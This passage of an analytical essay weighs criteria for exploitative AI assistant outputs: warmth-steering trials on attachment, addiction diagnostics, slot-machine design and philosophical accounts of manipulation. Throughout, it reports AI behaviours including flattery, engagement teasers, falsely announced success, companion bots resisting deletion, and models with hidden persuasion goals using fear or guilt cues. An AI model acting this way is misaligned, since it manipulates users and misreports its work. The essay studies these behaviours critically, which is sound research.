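
The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one session. They talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, each at one of five doses. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. Most comparisons are between the two positive doses, which I'll call the warm models, and the two negative ones,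 the cold models. Each pair had about 800 people in the main trial.

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and how likeable the model was, from 0 to 100. The warm model led on engagingness by 11 points in the first session and by 4 in the twentieth. Its rating fell by 0.17 points a session while the cold model's rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the cold model's rising ratings. Participants found the two equally helpful throughout. Ratings and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of about λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1.

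Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations with the AI were finished for the week. Over the month, distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm model. Distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all doses, and somewhat faster at the warmer ones. People who had used the warm model also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start.

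The researchers then fitted a trend in liking and a trend in wanting to each participant and sorted people by the direction of the two:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They treat the 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency, though this is a statistical profile and not a clinical diagnosis. The reported odds ratio of 1.28 implies that about 25% of warm-model users and 21% of cold-model users fitted it. The number needed to harm is how many people must have an exposure for one extra person to be affected:

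1 / (0.254 − 0.210) ≈ 23.

The warm model produced about 35 extra cases among its 800 users. The number needed to harm was 11 for people who discussed personal matters with a warm model, compared with those who discussed policy with a cold one, which means about one extra case for every 11 people.

The warm model did not detectably improve wellbeing compared with the cold one. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so any benefit or harm was probably small. The warm model improved people's mood just after a conversation, but that effect faded over the month. Participants who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

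Other studies of wellbeing are also discouraging. Fortune (2026) cites one in which first-year students texted daily with a chatbot built to act like an "ideal friend", apparently without benefit. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in which lonely people turned to chatbots for company and may have become lonelier as a result.

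### Doubts about the pattern

The rise in separation distress came mainly in the last week, as Kirk and colleagues point out. On the first three Fridays, participants knew that the conversations would resume on Monday. On the fourth, they were losing the model for good, so the same statement referred to a bigger loss. Someone who scored 40, 40, 40 and 48 would have a fitted trend of +2.4 points a week and count as wanting the AI more and more, although nothing had changed for three weeks. The ending can't explain the whole rise, since both groups faced it and distress rose faster at warmer doses. But that difference in slope is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

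Sadness at parting is also a strange measure of wanting. In Robinson and Berridge's sense, wanting needn't be conscious, a point that *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* also stresses. In one experiment, cocaine users kept pressing a button for a dose so low that they insisted it was a placebo. Separation distress looks more like withdrawal, the unpleasant feeling after a drug wears off. Robinson and Berridge developed their theory partly against the view that people keep taking drugs to escape withdrawal, so a measure of distress suits that view better than theirs.

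Kirk and colleagues anticipated doubts about self-reports and added a behavioural test. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could either leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. Those who said goodbye (44%) reported much more separation distress than those who left (65.6 against 35.9), which suggests that the distress ratings have some validity. The test gives little support to the claim about warmth, because people said goodbye to the cold model about as often, and the rates were raised at the coldest dose.

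The profile of rising wanting and falling liking is common with the cold model too. Across the whole trial, wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%. If the two trends were unrelated, 0.68 × 0.41, or 28%, would show both. Only 23% did, so wanting and liking tended to move together, and the profile's frequency alone is not evidence of a special process. Random assignment makes the difference between the warm and cold groups meaningful evidence, but that result comes from a one-sided test with p = 0.025, and any fall in liking counted, however slight.

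People also didn't come to dislike the warm model. Its engagingness fell by only about 3 points over the month, and it still finished ahead of the cold one. People could have wanted the warm model more partly because they liked it more.

Comparisons between the two trials are weaker still, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single session. Participants were twice as likely to say goodbye after the month as after the single session, but the researchers accept that they can't draw a causal conclusion from this. Random assignment within each trial gives better evidence. The warm model raised interest in future AI companionship after four weeks of use, but had no significant effect a month after a single session.

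Healthy human bonds also lose excitement while attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues reply that a good relationship gives something in return as it matures, whereas their participants' sense of being connected and understood fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer models. This is a good reply, and it improves the criterion by adding a measure of what the person gets. But the trial had no group that talked to a human stranger for ten minutes a day, and those conversations might have lost their appeal too.

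### From behaviour to the brain

Even a clear split between wanting and liking wouldn't show that an assistant had sensitised anyone's dopamine system. Novelty wears off, habits form, and people get sad when things end, all of which could produce the same pattern without sensitisation. Inferring a brain circuit from behaviour has the same weakness as what neuroscientists call reverse inference, which is inferring a mental process from brain activity that other processes could also have caused.

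Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of users become sensitised and all of them show the profile, along with 21% of everyone else. The share of people with the profile who are sensitised would then be

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.21) ≈ 9%.

Arguments based on chatbot design are even weaker. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* points out that chatbots share constant availability, quick personalised feedback and little interpersonal risk with established behavioural addictions, but search engines have all of these features too.

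Brain imaging could in principle help distinguish wanting from liking, but the existing studies measure other things. For *Mapping generative AI use in the human brain* (2026), Wang, Gan and colleagues scanned 222 students in China who used chatbots. Students who used them more for emotional support or companionship had less grey matter in the left amygdala and a nearby part of the temporal lobe, and reported more depression and social anxiety. The scans measured the brain's structure on one occasion, not its response to a chatbot. Wang and colleagues think the difference may partly have come first and led some students to seek support from AI.

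PsyPost's *Brain scans shed light on why women develop romantic feelings* describes work by Siyu Jin and colleagues on romantic attachment to AI companions, a different question from whether wanting outgrows liking. Two other teams recorded electrical activity at the scalp, a method poorly suited to measuring the deep brain structures involved in reward. Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues (2026), in *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI*, gave 40 people social feedback that supposedly came from a human or an AI. *Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs*, a study of 30 people, describes the brain mechanisms behind satisfaction with conversational AI as poorly understood.

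Researchers have scanned reward regions during simpler exchanges. Parts of the striatum responded less to a machine than to a person, as in the studies of sharing money and cooperating. *Social-interactive reward elicits similar neural response in autism and typical development* reports this for replies that expressed agreement, and *Functional Neuroimaging of Human Hypothalamus in Socioemotional Behavior* reviews an experiment that found it for conversation with a robot. Neither result shows how weeks of talking to a modern assistant would affect these regions.

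A better study would scan the same people before and after those weeks, and check whether their response to a cue such as the app's icon grew while their enjoyment didn't. The results would still be hard to interpret. Drug cues activate the dorsal striatum in people with addiction, which some researchers take as a sign of habit, but Robinson and Berridge think it could equally reflect wanting. The setting also matters, because people don't expect to get the drug in a scanner, just as they don't on an aeroplane.

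### Weeks of data

An assistant can't apply this criterion to a single reply, because one conversation doesn't show a trend. A month of remembered conversations would show how often the user returned, but not how much they enjoyed them unless the assistant kept asking. A trainer comparing two drafts can't see a trend either. Even if a user's wanting and liking diverged after twenty sessions, the trainer wouldn't know which replies were responsible.

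An auditor could run a long trial to identify kinds of behaviour to limit in training. The dose curve makes it harder to decide where to set the limit. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their model at λ = 0.28, on the rising part of the curve, which peaks near 0.5. A developer who removed only the most effusive behaviour, which users already dislike, could leave the model close to the dose that produced the most attachment.

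## Compulsive use and what addiction science can diagnose

Clinicians diagnose addiction mainly by assessing whether a patient has lost control of the behaviour and how it is harming them. They can do this without measuring whether the patient's wanting has outgrown their liking. This suggests another criterion, by which an output is exploitative if it foreseeably contributes to loss of control and impairment, meaning serious harm to things like sleep, work or relationships.

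### The two diagnoses

The World Health Organization's disease classification, the ICD-11, includes gaming disorder. CISMeF's *Gaming disorder*, an entry in a French medical catalogue, lists three features: impaired control over gaming, gaming taking precedence over other interests and daily activities, and continuing to game or gaming more despite negative consequences. The pattern must also cause marked distress or significant impairment, and it normally has to last a year.

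American psychiatrists use a different manual, the DSM. Its current edition, the DSM-5-TR, keeps the nine criteria for gambling disorder set out in the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic Criteria for 312.31 Gambling Disorder*. In shortened form, the person:

1. needs to bet more money to get the same excitement
2. is restless or irritable when cutting down
3. has repeatedly failed to control, cut back or stop
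4. is often preoccupied with gambling
5. often gambles when distressed
6. returns another day to win back losses
7. lies about how much they gamble
8. has put a relationship, job or opportunity at risk, or lost one
9. relies on others for money.

A diagnosis requires at least four of these criteria within 12 months, in a pattern that causes clinically significant impairment or distress. Two patients can each meet four criteria without sharing any. Someone can also meet four without ever having tried to stop, so the requirement of impairment or distress is very important.

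Heavy use, habit and dependence can each occur without addiction, which involves loss of control and continued use despite harm. Neither manual includes hours of use in its criteria. A programmer who consults an assistant 200 times a day is a heavy user, and may be better off for it. Someone who opens the app whenever they sit down on a train has a habit, a behaviour that a cue sets off with little thought. Dependence can mean that the body has adapted to a drug and reacts when the person stops taking it, as happens to some patients who take opioids exactly as prescribed. It can also mean reliance, as when a blind person uses an assistant to read the post.

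### Applying the criterion

To contribute to harm, an output has to make it more likely than a plain alternative would. Let H be the outcome in which a user loses control of their use and suffers impairment. For an output o and a plain alternative o₀, the condition is

P(H | o) > P(H | o₀).

A single reply will rarely change this probability measurably, but a policy can. Suppose a developer's assistant answers every "good night" with a teaser, and this raises the rate of H from 1.0% to 1.2% of users. Among a million users, that is 2,000 more cases of H. The developer could foresee this increase from a trial, though no single conversation would reveal it.

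The criterion can lead to different verdicts on the same text, depending on the user. Reply D, which is accurate and lively, is fine for a user who works evenings and sleeps until ten. Another lively hour at 1 a.m. is harder to defend if the user has told the assistant that they keep missing work and have twice tried to stop. This seems right, since a bartender should also treat a regular differently after learning that they are trying to quit drinking. However, the criterion misses lesser harms. Reply B, which calls a mediocre story brilliant, could mislead the user for years without causing any impairment a clinician would recognise.

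### What makes a slot machine hard to leave

Gambling researchers have studied for decades which product features encourage compulsive play. Slot machines have a reputation as one of the most addictive forms of gambling. *Associations Between Taq1A/C957T Polymorphic Variants and Autonomic Responsivity*, a study of slot-machine players, attributes this reputation mainly to fast, extended play and rewards that arrive at random.

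Psychologists call a rule for delivering rewards a schedule. On a fixed-ratio schedule, say, every fifth press pays. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number of presses varies around an average. A slot machine uses a close relative, the random-ratio schedule, in which every play has the same chance p of winning regardless of what came before. The probability that the first win comes on play n is

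P(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ p,

and the average wait is 1/p plays. With p = 0.2, the average is five, but runs of ten losses are common enough (0.8¹⁰, or 11%) that a losing streak gives players little reason to think the machine has stopped paying.

Random rewards also stay surprising. In the earlier example, nightly praise stopped producing a reward prediction error once the user had learned to expect it. If each play has a one-in-five chance of a reward of 10 and otherwise gives nothing, the player's expectation settles around 2. Each win then produces an error of 10 − 2 = +8, however long the player has been playing.

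Faster play increases a gambler's hourly losses and leaves less time to reconsider. On a machine that pays back 90% of the money staked, a $1 bet loses 10 cents on average, so a gambler loses an average of $30 an hour at 300 plays an hour and $90 at 900.

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009), 40 healthy volunteers played a two-reel machine with six symbols on each reel. Either the player or the computer picked a symbol on the left reel, and the player won 50p if the right reel stopped on the same one. A sixth of spins won, a third stopped one position away from a match, and half missed by more. After each spin, players rated how pleased they were and how much they wanted to continue.

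When players had picked the symbol themselves, near misses pleased them less than clear misses but made them want to play more, which looks like wanting without liking within a single spin. A second group of 15 played in a brain scanner. Parts of the striatum and insula that responded to wins were also more active after near misses than after clear misses.

But people who want to continue don't always do so. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, tested whether near misses keep people playing. Students played 300 rounds at 5 cents each, after which the machine stopped paying out without their knowledge. Near misses replaced the wins for some students, and losses that looked less like wins replaced them for others. Among the 178 who played past round 300, the type of loss made no significant difference to how long they kept playing (p = 0.148). Two experiments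 with pigeons found no clear effect either.

Pisklak and colleagues also found problems in the studies usually cited for the effect. In one, wins came only after near misses, and the play after a near miss won 75% of the time, which gave players good reason to keep going. The null results aren't decisive, though, because the test may be insensitive. In a further pigeon experiment, even a signal that reliably predicted food failed to prolong pecking once the food stopped.

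The evidence on losses disguised as wins is somewhat better. On a machine with many paylines, a player can bet $2, get 50 cents back and hear the winning music. Graydon, Stange and Dixon (2018), in *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, gave 32 students with slot-machine experience 100 spins to use on any of four games. Two games paid back 115% of the stakes and two paid back 85%. One game in each pair had a moderate number of disguised losses and the other had none. Most players preferred the 115% game with disguised losses and chose to continue with it. The disguised losses therefore seem to have influenced their choice between games that paid the same, without stopping them from noticing which games paid better.

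Sound helps disguise slot machine losses as wins. In *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, winning sounds increased players' overestimates of how often they had won. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) instead played a negative sound after disguised losses. Players then reacted to these outcomes more as they did to ordinary losses, judging by how long they paused before the next spin, and their estimates of how often they had won fell.

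### Is a chatbot a slot machine?

Variable quality alone does little to show that chatbots work like slot machines. People sometimes make the comparison because chatbot answers vary in quality and users can't tell whether the next one will be good, but fishing, second-hand bookshops and conversations with friends are unpredictable in the same way.

The comparison also leaves out two differences. First, a slot machine player can't affect the odds, whereas a user who explains a problem better usually gets a better answer. An answer that almost works is also informative. Pisklak and colleagues contrast slot machines with basketball free throws, where a near miss helps the player correct the next shot. Debugging a program with an assistant is more like the free throws. Second, a good answer often ends the session. Someone who wanted a spreadsheet formula can close the app once they have it, while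 a win on a slot machine gives the player money to keep playing.

The closest match is probably the button that generates another answer to the same request. Assistants usually choose their words partly at random, so each press gives a new answer in seconds, with no thought required from the user. In open-ended role-play, where no answer completes the task, a user could keep pressing it for hours. The claim about variability could be tested by comparing two assistants with the same average quality. If it is right, users of the more erratic one should more often try to stop and fail. The claim would be wrong if those users merely found the assistant annoying and left.

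Disguised losses, where a slot machine plays winning music over a loss, are a better comparison. An assistant does something similar when it announces success though its code doesn't run, or calls a weak story brilliant. Scarfe's result suggests that assistants could remedy this by reporting failure clearly.

Other parts of the gambling diagnosis don't apply to AI assistants. Users bet nothing in most conversations, so they have no losses to win back and no need for others' money, although companion apps that charge for more conversation are closer to gambling.

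### Judging the product as well as the person

Diagnostic criteria for addiction apply to people, but a developer needs to judge a product. In 2022, the psychologist Ashley Gearhardt and the neuroscientist Alexandra DiFeliceantonio judged highly processed food using criteria from the US Surgeon General's 1988 report on nicotine. That report had concluded that tobacco is addictive because it causes compulsive use, alters mood through its effects on the brain, and reinforces the behaviour of taking it. Gearhardt and DiFeliceantonio added a fourth criterion, that the product triggers strong urges or cravings.

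Gearhardt and DiFeliceantonio then checked the evidence for each criterion. People with diabetes or heart disease often can't cut down on highly processed foods even when their health depends on it, which suggests compulsive use. Sugar and fat raise dopamine in the striatum about as much as nicotine does. People and animals will work to get these foods, and most of the foods people crave are highly processed. They concluded that highly processed foods meet the standard that tobacco met.

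Someone could make a similar case against chatbots. The warm model in the steering trial briefly improved people's mood, and its users were sadder when the conversations ended. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive* cites a study of young adults in Bogotá who, under some conditions, found using AI tools more reinforcing than money. But coffee and football would also score highly on the same checklist. The argument about food is persuasive partly because it compares foods, and few people lose control over apples. The equivalent for an assistant is to compare versions of it and see whether one causes more compulsive use than another.

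### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab made such a comparison in a randomised trial, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or a voice with a more engaging personality with personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use.

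By the end, participants were on average less lonely but also socialised less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show that ChatGPT caused either change. A separate trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), compared people who used a companion chatbot with people who played word games, both for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, though the chatbot users reported more desire to connect with other people after one week and after two.

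Phang and colleagues reported that the voice versions led to less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text, after adjusting for how long people used them. That adjustment is risky because participants chose how much to use the chatbot after being assigned a version. If an engaging voice keeps people talking, adjusting for talking time removes part of its effect. The October 2025 revision of the full trial report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever version they had.

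This is weak support for blaming the engaging personality. Most participants did little more than the required 140 minutes, which may have been too little for a difference to appear, and more than 60% of recruits didn't finish. The researchers also first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so they would have missed any earlier change. However, the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. Talking more may make people worse off, or people who are already doing badly may talk more.

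The companion study used automatic classifiers to label emotional content in over 3 million real ChatGPT conversations, and it followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode. Most of these users almost never showed a given sign of emotional use, such as seeking support, but for a few it appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over time, these signs stayed level or declined for most users and increased for a small group. Gambling is similarly uneven, and Clark and colleagues estimate that it becomes dysfunctional for 1 to 5% of people. An average over all users could therefore look healthy even if a small minority were in serious trouble.

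### Do the scales measure illness or enthusiasm?

Questionnaires on problematic chatbot use often borrow their items from addiction research. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue in *People are not becoming “AIholic”* that this approach can classify ordinary enthusiasm as an illness without adequate evidence that users suffer negative consequences or impairment.

A student writing a thesis with an assistant may think about the assistant often, use it more than last year, get irritable when it goes down in deadline week, and turn to it when stressed. If "gambling" is replaced with "chatbot" in the DSM list, the student meets four criteria. A questionnaire that counts symptoms without requiring impairment or distress would class this student's productive use as a disorder.

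Cut-offs can make this worse. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* counts scores at or above the 75th percentile as high, so about a quarter of the original sample had to score high, and would have even if everyone had used AI half as much. The scale's developers say it isn't a diagnostic tool and that a high score doesn't indicate clinical addiction, but its name still includes the word "addiction".

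Social media research has had the same problem. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) questions the practice of adding up criteria taken from substance use and classifying people by the total. The objection also applies to the OpenAI and MIT trial, which measured problematic use with a similar scale. A higher score in that trial is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't mean that anyone had an addiction.

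Some people do report impairment. Karen Shen and colleagues at the University of British Columbia analysed 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or feared they were becoming so. According to The Brighter Side of News' *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more*, the posts repeatedly described chatbot use interfering with sleep, work, school and relationships. These posters selected themselves and nobody examined them, so the study can't show how common the problem is or whether a clinician would diagnose addiction. Still, the problems they described seem to go beyond enthusiasm.

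Reviews published in 2026 are cautious about diagnosing chatbot addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots and found that none established a behavioural addiction. The researchers distinguish relying on a chatbot for reassurance, which need not be a disorder, from losing control or continuing despite real harm. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviews possible causes of compulsive use in vulnerable people without proposing a new diagnosis. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* also notes that addiction to social chatbots is not an official diagnosis.

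In 2017 Billieux co-wrote a proposal, led by Daniel Kardefelt-Winther, to define behavioural addiction by persistent behaviour that causes significant distress or functional impairment, so the two sides agree on what to look for. They disagree about whether anyone has found it in chatbot users. In better studies, researchers would ask users about missed work and failed attempts to stop, confirm the answers with someone who knows them, and follow them for long enough to see whether the chatbot use came before the distress or impairment.

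The same proposal excludes behaviour that another disorder explains better, or that is a way of coping. Under that rule, a depressed person who talks to an assistant until 4 a.m. might have depression but not an addiction. The distinction matters for treatment, but much less for judging the assistant, because a product can worsen a problem it didn't start. If the user at 1 a.m. has said they meant to stop at midnight and were late for work twice this week, the harm from another teaser is foreseeable with or without a diagnosis.

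## Persuasion and manipulation

Reply C would be objectionable even if the user lost no sleep and missed no work, because its teaser about the ending brings them back by playing on their curiosity. Philosophers call this kind of influence manipulation, and it suggests a criterion that doesn't depend on harm. An output is exploitative if it changes what a person believes, feels or does by some means other than giving them good reasons. This criterion is vague, and philosophers disagree about how to make it precise.

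Four cases help to show where they disagree:

- **The warning.** A heavy smoker asks whether it's worth quitting at 60. The assistant gives the figures, then describes accurately and vividly what it is like to be short of breath all day.
- **The appeal.** Someone asks whether to give £50 to a malaria charity, and the assistant tells the true story of one child who had the disease.
- **The pep talk.** Before a job interview, someone asks for a ridiculous amount of praise. The assistant supplies it and says that this is what it is doing.
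- **The sales argument.** A rail company's assistant tells a customer who is choosing between train and plane that the train emits much less carbon. This is true, but the assistant uses it only because similar customers tend to book after hearing it. It would have used a bad argument that worked as well.

### Four accounts of manipulation

One common idea, discussed in Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026), is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers influences that change behaviour without the person thinking at all, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. None of the four cases would then count as manipulation, but neither would guilt trips or nagging, which leave people able to think. A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, including the warning,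 the appeal, the pep talk and even dressing up for a date. We could treat fitting emotions as part of reason, but deciding which emotions are fitting is more or less the original question.

A second account defines manipulation as hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The warning, the appeal, the pep talk and the carbon argument are all visible, but the reason for choosing the carbon argument is not. Whether that argument is manipulative under this account depends on whether the choice counts as part of the influence, which it probably should. *DISARM-ing the Hidden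 Puppetmaster* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI agents with hidden incentives changed users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations, and those users didn't know why they were getting that advice.

Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), argues that manipulation needn't be hidden. In one example, taken from Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter how frightened her parents will be if she goes to New York, until she cancels the trip out of guilt. She can see what he is doing. In another, from Moti Gorin, Adams and Wilson are competing for the same promotion. Because Wilson is a recovering alcoholic, Adams keeps offering her drinks and praising drunkenness, and is open about why. The companion chatbots that tried to talk users out of deleting the app also did so fairly openly.

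Klenk concedes that the hidden-influence account solves a problem. When people see how someone is influencing them, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence if they go along willingly, and it looks like coercion if they go along unwillingly. Anyone who accepts that manipulation can be open needs another way to distinguish it from both persuasion and coercion.

Noggle's own account, from 1996, defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the decision. The smoker's fear is a problem only if it exceeds the danger. The charity appeal is fine if the child's case is typical and the story doesn't crowd out something more relevant, such as what the charity does with £50. The job candidate has no false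 beliefs and perhaps a bit more confidence. The sales argument is also fine, because it gives the rail customer a true belief that bears on the choice.

Philosophers who favor this approach disagree about whose standards count. Some count influence as manipulation only if the influencer regards the belief or emotion as faulty. On that view, an assistant that praised a mediocre story because it mistook it for a brilliant one would be wrong but not manipulative. Others ask only whether the belief or emotion is in fact faulty. This test seems more useful for an assistant, since it's unclear whether a language model regards anything as faulty in the required sense.

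Neither version handles nagging or peer pressure well, because these can work without giving anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In 2025 Noggle extended his account to cover influence that works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. A user who thinks they ought to go to bed but stays up because of a teaser has made this kind of mistake, even if the teaser is truthful. The same might be true of a user who stays up for D, though it seems harsh to call a reply manipulative just because it is interesting.

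Klenk proposes that someone manipulates a person if they choose a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to that person. He first called this carelessness but now calls it indifference. He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" made people think of lazy manipulators, when many manipulators plan with great care.

The sales argument is manipulative on this account, even though it is true and relevant. Whether the warning and the appeal are manipulative depends on why the assistant chose them. Describing breathlessness is manipulative if the assistant does it merely because fear gets results, but not if it does so because figures don't convey what the disease is like. The pep talk is an awkward case for Klenk, because nobody says "you're a genius" to reveal a reason. The request gives the assistant a reason to say it, but the account requires reasons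 to be revealed to the candidate.

| | Bypassing reason (loose version) | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | manipulative | not | not, if the fear fits the risk | depends why it was chosen |
| Appeal | manipulative | not | not, if the child's case is typical | depends why it was chosen |
| Pep talk | manipulative | not | not | manipulative, read literally |
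| Sales argument | not | manipulative, if the choice counts | not | manipulative |

Some philosophers conclude that no single definition will work. Shlomo Cohen, for example, treats manipulation as a cluster of features that come in degrees, none of them essential. They may well be right, but the lack of a single definition matters less than it seems to, because on all four accounts a teaser with nothing behind it is a fairly clear case of manipulation and an honest, kind reply like A is not. The accounts differ mostly on the sales argument.

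### Manipulation without intention

Many definitions of manipulation require intent, which makes them hard to apply to AI. If an assistant's training rewards return visits, and users come back more often after replies that happen to end with a teaser, training can make teasers more likely. This can happen even if nobody chose to exploit users and the model doesn't represent their weaknesses.

On Klenk's account, this can still be manipulation, because the assistant writes teasers that brought people back, regardless of whether they gave anyone a good reason to return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses a similar algorithm, which tries out notifications and layouts and keeps whatever increases engagement. It also describes two alternative views, that such a system manipulates only in a looser sense, or that the manipulation lies in the designer's failure to take enough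 care. The choice between these views affects who is to blame, but the developer has to fix the same behaviour in every case.

Whether a reply is indifferent probably depends on why raters scored it well. Training also favours reply A because it scored well, so the charge of indifference might seem to apply to A too. But if raters liked A because it explained why the middle of the story drags, then giving reasons is part of why the model writes replies like A. Raters usually have mixed motives, so indifference has to come in degrees.

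Without knowing the assistant's intentions, the rail company can partly test whether the quality of an argument affects the assistant's choice to use it. The company could give the assistant a route on which the two options emit almost the same amount of carbon. If the assistant still leads with carbon for customers who respond to it, the quality of the argument had little influence on its choice.

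### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four axes along which definitions of manipulation vary and how each might be measured, but doesn't settle on a definition.

An incentive exists for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward a system receives in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a diagram of what causes what. For the flattering reply B, part of the diagram would be

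reply → user's belief that the story is brilliant → rating.

The system's reward depends on the user's belief, which its actions can change, so it has an incentive to control that belief. The assistant giving the warning may have no such incentive, if nothing in its training depends on whether people quit smoking. A system with the incentive may never learn to act on it. Carroll and colleagues also note that a longer planning horizon creates more opportunities to influence the user. A system rewarded for one click can't make anyone addicted in a single step, but one rewarded for a month of use might do so over many steps.

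One definition of intent avoids claiming that the system has a mind. It says a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One sign of intent would be that the system adapts, for example by switching to something else that brings users back when teasers stop working. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation that leaves it out would count a system as a manipulator even if it tried something harmful only once, at random.

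Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't agree. The daughter who cancelled her trip fits neither description very well. She knew about the guilt trip and presumably didn't welcome it, but she could still have gone to New York.

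Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of harm on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Whether an action counts as harmful then depends on what it is compared with. B does harm compared with A, but perhaps not compared with no reply. Using the person's original state as the baseline would make every change a harm, including learning something. They mention systems that choose the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if they didn't influence students.

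The four cases look different on these axes. The pep talk is open and probably harmless, though there is an incentive to provide it if praise earns good ratings. The appeal costs the donor £50, but the donor may well think the money well spent, and a general-purpose assistant earns nothing from the donation. The sales argument has a strong incentive behind it and a hidden selection process, and may do no harm whatever, since the customer gets to the same city. This is a better description than a bare "manipulative", but someone still has to decide how much weight each axis gets. (Regulators have made different choices here; the EU's AI Act, for one, requires significant harm or the likelihood of it.)

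### What makes AI persuasive

Experiments suggest that the sales argument is close to how AI persuasion usually works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) summarises large experiments published as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Models were persuasive mainly because their replies were rich in facts. Model size and tailoring to the individual mattered less. In another set of experiments, in the US, Canada and Poland, models persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

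A reply full of facts can still be inaccurate or one-sided, even though rational persuasion is supposed to consist of giving people facts. If a developer rewards a model for changing minds, the model includes facts because they change minds, which is what Klenk objects to. A reader who sees only the reply can't tell whether the model left out equally good facts on the other side.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured manipulation in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, personal finance and health. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on a policy or on which of two food supplements they preferred. About a third then read one-sided information cards. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving their view in one direction. The researchers instructed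 the model to use specific manipulative techniques with half of these people. With the other half, they gave it no such instructions and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had chances to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a fictitious campaigning charity. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if it moved further in the direction it already leaned, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint of 50 towards the model's goal.

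Another language model also checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency and maligning other groups. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. The 8.8% figure is arguably more worrying, since a company could easily give an assistant a sales target without asking it to manipulate anyone.

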